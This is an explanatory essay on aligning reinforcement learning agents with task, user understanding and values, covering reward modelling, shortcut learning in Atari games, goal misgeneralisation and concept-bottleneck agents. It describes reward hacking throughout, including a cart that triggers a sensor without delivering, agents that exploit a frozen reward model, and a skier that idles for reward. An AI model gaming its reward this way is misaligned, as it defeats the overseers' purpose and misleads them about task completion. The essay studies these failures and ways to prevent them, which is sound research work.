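# Aligning reinforcement learning agents with a user's understanding as well as the task reward

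## What an agent can be aligned with

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment (whatever it interacts with) changes, and a number called the reward scores the step. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward over time. Engineers have used this approach for game-playing programs, robots, self-driving cars and chatbots. In every case somebody has to decide what earns reward, and what they write down may differ from what they want done, from how they think the agent works, and from what they would consider right. "Alignment" usually means bringing an agent's behaviour into line with what people want, but the term leaves open which of these things the behaviour should match.

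### The decision process

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the player, the ball and the opponent in a video game. An action is anything the agent can do in that state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. After the action, the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) calls each such step a transition and records it as the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

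An agent that considered only its next reward would make poor long-term choices, so training aims to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which makes the quicker path slightly better. Only the immediate reward matters if γ is 0, and there is no discounting if γ is 1, which is harmless when the task has a known end.

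The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, collects these pieces into a list of five: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a), and γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. The value of a policy π from a starting state is its expected return,

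V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. There is no user anywhere in the list. R simply comes with the problem, and a policy can be optimal in the full technical sense whatever anybody thinks of it.

### Four things to match

Reinforcement learning research uses "goal" in two senses. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines in detail, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. In this sense, "goal" and "reward" are almost synonyms. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the literature also uses "goal" for concrete accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. "Task goals" and "task reward"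 are therefore easily confused, and a claim that an agent is aligned with its task can refer to either.

An agent can be aligned with four targets. The specified reward is the numerical signal that training maximises. The intended task is the outcome the designer or user wanted that signal to produce. The user's understanding consists of the concepts, reasons, and beliefs about the world and the agent that the user draws on to think about the task. It leads to expectations, which are conditions on the agent's behaviour that the user relies on, whether or not anyone has stated them. The user's values are what the user considers right or important beyond completing the task.

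Suppose a nurse sends a self-driving cart to deliver medicine across a hospital. The cart's designer set its reward to 10 points when a sensor at the delivery point fires, minus one point per minute of the trip, with no discounting. The cart has four routes.

| Route | Minutes | Points | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | The cart triggers the delivery sensor without delivering anything |
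| 2 | 4 | 6 | The cart delivers, through a ward the nurse believes is locked |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | The cart delivers as the nurse expects, but passes an open consulting room |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | The cart delivers as the nurse expects and protects patients' privacy |

A cart that only maximises points takes Route 1. If it must also complete the intended task, Route 1 is ruled out and it takes Route 2. If it must also behave as the nurse expects, it takes Route 3, and if it must also respect the nurse's concern for privacy, it takes Route 4. In each case the cart follows the permitted policy with the highest return, but each added requirement leaves fewer policies to choose from. Ranking four carts by points, one on each route, would therefore put the least aligned cart first and the most aligned last.

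Route 2 is the debatable case. The medicine arrives early, but the cart's model of the building differs from the nurse's about a door, so the nurse cannot predict where the cart will be or find it if it breaks down. Yet the nurse is wrong about the door, and one could reasonably say that the nurse's belief needs correcting, rather than the cart's route.

A cart also need not meet the requirements in this order. It could take a route that surprises everyone and still protect privacy perfectly. Understanding covers the cart's reasons as well as its route. Suppose a cart keeps to the expected corridor only because it has learned to follow a cleaner who walks that way. The table would not distinguish this cart from one that finds its own way, but the nurse would want it replaced on learning how it worked.

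### Where the distinction comes from

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents whose decisions pass through named concepts that a person can read and correct. In their conclusion, they call for agents that match a "human user's understanding and knowledge" as well as the goals of the task. They word the aim a little differently in the impact statement, where they write that people should be able to understand and revise an agent's decisions to fit "the beliefs and values of a human user".

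These are different demands. A belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, as the nurse's is, and values are not about how the world works. An agent could fit what its user knows and still violate what its user values, as on Route 3. Delfosse and colleagues do not dwell on the difference, and their experiments did not require them to, since they chose which concepts to remove and simulated the expert feedback. The two sentences are best read as a statement of the method's purpose.

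Delfosse and colleagues are clearer about the gap between the specified reward and the intended task. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. They call this an ill-defined reward. "Task goals" in their conclusion therefore has to mean the intended task rather than the score.

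### The reward-centred account

An older approach treats alignment as finding the right reward and does not consider the user's understanding separately. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave this approach an influential formal statement in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act, assumes the actions are optimal, and infers the reward they maximize. They saw two flaws in using this method for alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of making it for the person. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently is a bad teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate.

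Their remedy was a game for two players, a human and a robot. It has states, transitions and a discount factor like any decision process, but both players act, and the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both receive the same reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

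In one of their examples, the human makes two office items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes such behaviour, and initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to this human. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.04 in the first round but gained 3.2 in the second. This illustrates their general result that demonstrating expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach.

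A cart built on these lines would be unsure whether the nurse minds about the consulting room, and might ask. Murphy presents this caution as the main attraction of the approach, now usually called an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between human and machine, and that if designers could characterise the correct reward, they could simply program it in. The only private information in the game is θ. Both players observe the same state and each other's actions, and nothing in the game represents a human who is wrong about what an action leads to, such as a nurse who believes an open ward is locked. A recent extension by Li, Shi and colleagues, *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, goes some way towards representing such mistakes by adding the human's running estimate of what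 the robot believes. However, the robot's belief in their model still concerns only the human's preferences.

Assistance games have also been slow to become practical, because planning under uncertainty about θ is computationally hard. Most early versions had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals with an assistant that helps build houses in the game *Minecraft* without being told the plan. Working alone, their simulated human completed 70.8% of a house with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the figures were 79.8% and 158, and real players also needed significantly fewer actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as intractable at run time, but gives exact solutions for a class of games in which a single step removes the robot's uncertainty.

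The other reward-centred proposal has had far more practical influence. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define a solution to alignment as a policy that behaves in accordance with the user's intentions. They propose training a reward model on the user's feedback to represent what the agent should achieve, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They assume that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows the same two steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as part of the dominant way of training general AI assistants.

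Leike and colleagues write that reward functions are hard to design because the user has only an implicit understanding of the objective. They treat that understanding as a source from which to extract a reward, while Delfosse and colleagues treat it as something the finished policy has to fit. The distinction between "what" and "how" is also an old one. Sutton and Barto write in their *Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides that a goal should specify what we want and leave open how to achieve it. The nurse's complaint about Route 2 is only about how to achieve the goal.

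### Could a better reward do all the work?

A defender of the reward-centred account would answer the nurse by adding the ward and the consulting room to the reward, if they matter. The new reward gives the 10 points only when the medicine really arrives, still subtracts one point a minute, and also subtracts 6 points for entering the ward and 3 for passing the open room. Route 1 now scores −2, Route 2 scores 0, Route 3 scores 2, and Route 4 still scores 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning then selects Route 4, even though the reward has no term for anyone's understanding. On this view, the second kind of alignment adds nothing, because it only names reward terms that the designer forgot.

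*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that any fixed rule assigning one action to each state is optimal under a reward of +1 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for any other. Leike and colleagues give a broader version based on histories, which are complete records of what the agent saw and did. They consider the set of all histories that count as aligned behaviour and reward the agent if and only if its history belongs to that set. As long as the set is not empty, every optimal policy produces only histories in it. The set can reflect the user's expectations and values as well as the task.

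This is mathematically correct but helps a designer less than it seems to, because writing the +1/−1 reward requires already having the policy, and writing the other reward requires already knowing which histories belong in the set. The nurse could not have asked for the 6-point penalty, because forbidding a route makes no sense to someone who believes it is impossible. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may lack the capacity to represent the right function, that there may be too little data to learn it, that the model may generalise badly, and that the trained agent may fall short of optimal behaviour even with a correct reward. They reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the model kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

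Researchers also dispute whether one number can represent everything a person cares about. The 3-point penalty for the consulting room in effect treats exposing patients as equal to three minutes of delay. If the private route took nine minutes, it would earn 1 point, Route 3 would win with 2, and the cart would expose patients to save four minutes. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent that, but the cart would then accept a detour of up to a minute to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of an open door. No penalty is right for someone who thinks privacy and time have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable ends. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* finds that even rational preferences fit a plain sum of rewards only if they satisfy an additional axiom, additivity.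 Defenders reply that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and contests. Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

A user's expectations also pose a problem because they change when the user learns something. If the nurse learns that the ward is open, Route 2 is no longer a surprise, and the fixed penalty becomes a mistake even though the cart, the building and the reward are the same. The formalism allows the defender to include the nurse's beliefs in the state. But then somebody has to find out what the nurse believes and keep that record up to date, which is much of what advocates of alignment with a user's understanding were asking for. So far, the disagreement may be mostly about how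 to represent the user's beliefs.

An agent's reasons are harder to align through reward, because reward scores only what the agent does. A cart that follows the cleaner receives the same reward as a cart that finds its own way, until the cleaner is absent. Training on days without the cleaner would fix this, but only if the designers had realized that the cart might follow the cleaner. Experiments are needed to show whether designers can find such cases by refining rewards and tests alone, or have to examine the agent's reasons directly.

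## Why a high score does not show that an agent learned the intended task

The cart that follows the cleaner goes unnoticed because, in any decision process, a policy's expected return depends only on the states the policy reaches.

Let D be the set of states that a policy π can reach from its training start states. Suppose a second policy, π′, chooses each action with the same probability as π in every state in D, but can do anything elsewhere. Starting from the same states, both policies stay within D, and each possible run has the same probability under both. They therefore have the same expected score, V(π) = V(π′). If ten states lie outside D and each has four available actions, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, ways to assign one action to each of those states, and all the resulting policies have the same expected score.

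When several policies earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on other factors, such as the structure of the neural network, its initial weights and the order of its training tasks. Situations that are rare in training cause nearly the same problem as those that never occur. If a situation comes up in one training episode in a thousand, handling it completely wrong lowers the average return by at most a thousandth of the possible range, and training may well stop with the average return further than that below the maximum.

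A trained network applies one rule to every input instead of storing a separate action for each state. That rule is roughly what a user means by the agent's reasons. "Follow the cleaner" and "take the second corridor" are different rules that produce the same actions throughout D.

### Watching the wrong paddle

The Atari game *Pong* is a clear example. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the other misses. The computer moves the left paddle and the agent moves the right one. The agent's final margin ranges from −21 to 21. Trained agents win easily, and it is natural to assume they do so by watching the ball.

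When Delfosse and colleagues read an agent's choices as a decision tree, they found reason to doubt that a high score meant it had learned the intended task. At the point they inspected, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's height can stand in for the ball's because the game moves the opponent up and down after the ball with only a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the opponent and the ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 99.5%. The opponent may even indicate the ball's height more reliably than the ball itself, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

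Random play could overstate the link between the ball's height and the opponent's height for a skilled agent, which wins points by placing the ball where the opponent is not. But the agent most needs to know the ball's height when the ball is coming back, and the two heights matched just before that, when the opponent hit the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Agents that had easily beaten it dropped to the level of random play, including both conventional deep networks and the agent with the readable tree. An agent that never had access to the opponent's position plays both versions well, so the hidden version is not too hard in itself.

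Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had earlier failed to reveal the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would also look at, so the agents seemed to be playing for sensible reasons. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may be unfaithful to the network's workings or simply too coarse. Coarseness alone would be enough to explain the result, because a map shows where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it. An agent that tracks the ball and briefly checks the opponent's paddle could produce the same map as one that infers the ball's height from that paddle.

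The network might have failed the invisibility test simply because it had never received a screen with one paddle, and networks often fail on unfamiliar images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that largely avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which removes only the coincidence between the opponent's position and the ball's. This should make the game easier for anyone who is watching the ball, yet five of the six learning algorithms tested went from winning by between 5 and 20 points to losing by between 13 and 18. The sixth, IMPALA, still won, but its margin fell from 9 points to 6.

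### Making the games easier

That version of *Pong* belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 altered versions of over 30 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues change numbers in the console's memory while a game is running. For *Pong*, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that speed shows the ball is moving toward the agent, their program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

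Most of the alterations are meant to simplify the game, and the argument depends on this. An agent that does worse on a harder game may have learned the wrong rule, or it may have learned the right rule but lack the skill for the harder game. Testing it on a version that is no harder rules out the second explanation. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if human players do at least as well after it.

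The researchers recruited human players online for 15 games, with one alteration for each game. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 recorded minutes, then played the altered version for another 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes 128, because the rest had technical problems or had visibly stopped playing. (One passage of the paper gives 134, without explanation.) The agents had trained only on the originals, mostly for 200 million frames, or over 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The researchers tested them on 32 altered versions of 17 games, including the 15 that people played.

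The table gives average scores on the original and altered versions of six games. DQN and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and the last column shows the scores of a player that presses buttons at random.

| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still as the ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 → −21 |
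| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 0 → 1 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 → 0 |
| *Boxing*: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 2 → 1 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 138 → 126 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 244 → 202 |

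To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random player's score from each result and express the change as a share of the original lead. In *Pong*, PPO's lead over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85%. By this measure IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its lead on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. The ten include *Bowling*, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play on the altered version scores 90. People improved on 13 of the games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the alteration adds police cars and does not really simplify the game, and lost about 37% in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the deep agents lost between 67% and 98%.

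Altering the games did not always lower the agents' scores. When the enemy flyers in *Star Gunner* stop moving, IMPALA's score rises more than fivefold and DQN's fourfold. Averaged over all the altered games, IMPALA also scores higher than professional human testers. Nobody has established why IMPALA does this well. Blüml and colleagues attribute it to the network in one place and to the training procedure in another, but according to their appendix, the PPO agents also use an IMPALA-style network.

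They read the losses as proof that agents "consistently learn shortcuts", meaning decision rules that work in training because of a coincidence. This is right for *Pong*, where the alteration removes one identifiable coincidence. In other games, the scores support a weaker claim. In *Breakout*, PPO plays as well as ever when all the bricks turn red, but drops from 391 points to 4 when the paddle and ball turn red. Its rule evidently depends on the colour of the objects it has to track, but the score doesn't show what the rule is. The result in *Kangaroo* can be explained without a coincidence. Agents stay at the bottom because punching monkeys there earns reward, so when the monkeys are removed, the agents have never learned a reason to climb. The specified reward is at least partly at fault.

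### Is the comparison fair?

The people in this experiment had several advantages over the agents. They could learn during the test, while the agents' policies were frozen. Everyone played the original game first and had at least 25 minutes of practice before the altered version, which must account for part of their improvement. The paper also reproduces an instruction page for *Freeway* players, which states that all the cars have stopped. The averages are also imprecise because each game had about eight or nine players.

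The human players' steadiness is less impressive because they were often poor at the games. In *Pong* they lost by 15 points on average, while random play lost by 21 and professional testers won by 15. In *Boxing* they scored slightly below random play on the original game, so their scores had much less room to fall than those of an agent that wins by 94 points. The finding that a red boxer did not hurt their scores therefore doesn't show whether they can transfer a skill.

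In a stricter experiment, some players would start with the altered version without being told about the change, and the agents would keep training for the same 15 minutes. This would probably narrow the gap in some games but seems unlikely to close it, because several alterations plainly simplify the game. Crossing a road is no harder for a person or an agent when the traffic has stopped, yet DQN went from 27 crossings to none. The human results matter most when it is unclear whether a change makes the game easier, as with a new maze, but they are also least decisive in those cases.

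The comparison is therefore a lopsided test of human and machine intelligence, because people could adapt and the agents could not. That matters less to a user. Someone who deploys a frozen policy needs it to cope when the traffic stops, and could not have predicted from its training score that it would fail.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Without its cue, the *Pong* agent plays like a beginner, so its failure is obvious to anyone watching. Other agents stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is supposed to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco, Koch and others moved it in 2022, the trained agents ignored it and headed for the end of the level, as Delfosse and colleagues recount. The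 reward for reaching the coin was correct throughout, but while the coin was at the end of the level, an agent pursuing either goal would earn it.

CoinRun showed that an agent can learn an unintended goal, but not which of the possible goals it will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question in small mazes. Each maze contained an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, for 108 agents in all. They tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which combined six shapes and four colours, some of them new to the agents. For each pair, they placed both objects in 100 mazes and recorded which one the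 agent reached first.

Training had never asked these agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score s for each agent and assuming that the agent picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is a demanding assumption. If an agent favours A over B by two to one and B over C by three to one, it must favour A over C by six to one. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked the right object in about 90% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. (That figure covers a wider set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a decoy object in the maze.)

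So the agents had coherent preferences that nobody had specified. "Preference" here means only how often an agent reaches one object before another. A network that responds weakly to redness and strongly to crosses would also produce an orderly ranking, so nothing like a wish is needed to explain it. Still, a designer who rewards an agent for reaching red crosses also gives it a whole ranking of objects, without seeing that ranking.

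The reward was identical in every case, but agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. An agent trained on a red cross chose crosses of other colours over red objects of other shapes. One trained on a red diamond instead chose red objects of other shapes over diamonds of other colours, because diamonds were a weak cue for these networks. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest cue of all. Earlier work had found the same bias towards shape in image-recognition networks of this type, so the architecture probably explains much of it.

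Earlier training also affected what an agent pursued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds afterwards, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it barely learned to prefer the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model, shown here for the case where every feature is equally easy to learn. Each feature has a weight that starts at zero, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' weights. Training on an object raises both weights equally until its value reaches a fixed target, here 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond stays at 0.5, and cross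 gets 0.25, half of what it would get from training on the red cross alone. Reversing the stages leaves cross at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. The early goal persists because the second stage doesn't lower its weights, and it blocks the new goal because it already earns most of the reward.

The full model lets some features be stronger than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict outcomes for agents trained in two. Its error was about half that of guessing that every outcome was equally likely. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order has a real but small effect.

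These results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm in toy mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Brown and Young hope to extend the work to language models, which are trained in many more stages. The preference for crosses will not carry over to other systems, but the persistence of early goals may, since other research has found related effects in networks that learn tasks in sequence.

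### Training where the agent does worst

If some situations are too rare in training to affect what an agent learns, one remedy is to find them and train on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) turns this into a method with a guarantee. In its example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, but the mouse may instead learn the proxy goal of reaching the corner. A maze distinguishes the two goals if a mouse could do perfectly on the proxy goal and badly on the true one.

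Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of mazes, but in practice only gets within some small distance ε of the best average. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within ε, so training can produce it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.8 each time, the same mouse falls short of the best average by more than 0.72. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever the share of training mazes that distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner is no larger than ε. The theorem does not establish how often training will produce such a policy.

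Their alternative works with regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze θ and what the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π* of V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ).

Training minimises the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the mazes, instead of maximising the average return. This rules out the corner-seeking mouse, because the adversary would move the cheese out of the corner every time and the mouse's regret would exceed 0.8. A policy that can see which maze it is in can act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mix of mazes it later meets. This is the paper's second theorem, and it does not require anyone to guess the proxy goal in advance.

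In practice, a second program acts as the adversary and keeps changing the training mazes to raise the agent's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn mazes. The more advanced methods worked better, but some agents still learned the proxy. Real adversaries do not always find the worst maze, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far they fall short. The guarantee also needs a correction when the agent cannot observe its full situation.

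The method also assumes that training can reach the situations that matter, which limits what it can do for a user. The adversary needs a control that moves the cheese, and ordinary *Pong* has no control that separates the opponent from the ball. Blüml and colleagues had to build one by overwriting memory, and they knew what to separate because the shortcut was already known. A simulator for the hospital cart would need a setting that removes the cleaner, and its designers would include one only if they had thought to model the cleaner separately.

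The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those unusual situations. If the reward is wrong, the regret calculated from it will be wrong too. In *Kangaroo*, an agent that climbed straight to the joey would have high regret, measured in game points, so this method would train it to go back down and punch monkeys.

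## Policies built from concepts a user can read and correct

Delfosse and colleagues could find the *Pong* shortcut because they had designed their agent so that people could read its policy. A concept is a property or relation that a person can name, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action. Earlier bottleneck models mostly classified images by the properties of single objects, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Games depend more on relations between objects, so Delfosse and colleagues added a second bottleneck for relations and named their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

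### From the screen to an action

A SCoBot's policy has three parts. The object extractor, ω, takes the last few frames of the game and returns a list of objects with their class, present and previous coordinates, size, colour and orientation. The relation extractor, μ, applies a fixed set of functions to that list. Some functions need one object, such as its speed, and others need two, such as the distance between them along one axis. The output is a row of numbers, each with a name. The action selector, ρ, turns that row into an action. The whole policy is

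π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))),

and the screen has no other route to the action. A plain property, such as a paddle's height, can also pass through μ unchanged.

The action selector starts as a small neural network, because standard reinforcement learning trains networks well but trees poorly. Delfosse and colleagues then distil the network into a decision tree with an existing algorithm, VIPER, which fits a tree to the network's actions. VIPER also runs the tree in the game and adds the states it reaches, labelled with the network's choices, to the training data. Otherwise a slightly inaccurate copy would drift into situations the network never encountered. The finished tree is a set of yes/no questions, each comparing one concept with a threshold. Because the tree itself selects the actions, it cannot misrepresent the policy, as an importance map can.

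In *Skiing*, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. Suppose the skier is at horizontal position 70 and the left flag of the next pair is at 90. The object extractor lists both positions, and the relation extractor subtracts them to get a signed distance of 20. The tree then checks whether this distance is greater than 15 pixels. It is, so the agent presses RIGHT. (The threshold and the action come from a trained SCoBot, but the two positions are made up.) A user can see that this makes sense, because a skier that far to the left of the left flag would otherwise miss the gap.

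Trees need these relations more than networks do. If the vertical distance is a concept, a tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle with one test. A tree that has only the two heights must approximate the answer with a series of tests, checking whether the ball is above 60 and the paddle below 60, then the same for 70, and so on. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor, the trees did worse on six of nine games. Networks can do the subtraction themselves, so they did clearly worse on only one game, *Seaquest*.

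### Pruning and rewarding concepts

Users can correct a SCoBot by pruning its policy before training. They can remove objects or their properties, whole relations, a relation between one particular pair of objects, or actions. In *Pong*, a user could remove the displayed score, all colours, the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the buttons that do nothing.

The other kind of correction is to add a reward built from the concepts,

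R_exp(Γ) = Σ α_g · g,

where Γ is the row of relations, g is one of them, and α_g is a weight the user chooses. A negative weight on the vertical distance between paddle and ball, for example, penalises the agent for straying from the ball's height. Training then maximises the game's reward plus this one.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the *Pong* agent by pruning the opponent from its list of objects. The new agent wins by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned one, and it still plays well when the opponent is invisible. But the repair is crude, because a good player watches the opponent in order to send the ball where the opponent is not, and the pruned agent cannot do that. Deleting only the distance between the two paddles would be gentler but would probably fail, because the network could recompute that distance from the coordinates. A user may therefore have to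 remove an object that has legitimate uses to stop the agent from relying on it for a bad reason.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried the second kind of correction in *Pong*, as a remedy for sparse reward. An agent pressing buttons at random scores only if it hits the ball with the outer three pixels of its paddle and the opponent then misses. They estimated the chance of this at about 3% per attempt. At 60 steps per attempt, a point should take roughly 2,000 steps, and they measured 2,230. Rewarding the agent for staying level with the ball cut this to about 820. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, although the agents could still see it.

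*Kangaroo* needed a different fix because its specified reward favours punching. Delfosse and colleagues describe their extra reward as based on the distance between mother and joey, but their code never uses the joey's position. It checks which floor the kangaroo is on, rewards steps to the right on the lowest floor and to the left on the next, alternating from floor to floor, and adds a smaller reward for climbing. In effect, the designers wrote the route into the reward. The guided agent completed the level in every test, while deep agents and unguided SCoBots did not complete it. Guidance also removed ten actions in this game, eight of which combine a punch with a movement, so the guided kangaroo can punch only when standing still. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra reward and how much from the removed actions.

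In *Skiing*, the game's reward is reasonable but hard to learn from. The agent loses a few points at every step for time, and finds out only at the end how many gates it passed. The designers first added a reward at each step for being horizontally close to both flags, but the agent stopped between the flags and collected the maximum reward indefinitely. They then added a reward for downhill speed. The version in the main text rewards progress towards the flags instead of closeness, so stopping earns nothing extra. With it, the average score rose from −23,004 to −6,530. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, though it covers about 83% of the distance from random play (−17,098) to human play (−4,336).

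The stopped skier shows that a reward made of readable concepts can be misspecified as easily as any other. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. This helps explain the difference between the two *Skiing* rewards, since only the reward for progress, and not the one for closeness, nearly has this form. Preserving the optimal policies is desirable in *Skiing* because the game already rewards the right thing. In *Kangaroo* the designer wants to change them, yet the extra reward there also nearly has this form, since it rewards steps along the route and subtracts the same amount for steps back. It may therefore work mainly by making the rescue easier to discover, without making it more rewarding than the punching, in which case longer training could bring the punching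 back.

### Did readability cost any skill?

Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three training runs per agent. They tested the best saved version from each run on 20 episodes. The guided agents had both kinds of help where the designers thought it useful. The deep agent was a conventional network that took the screen as input.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Random | Human |
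|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| *Bowling* | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| *Boxing* | 97 | 69 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| *Freeway* | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 | 30 |
| *Kangaroo* | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| *Pong* | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
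| *Tennis* | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

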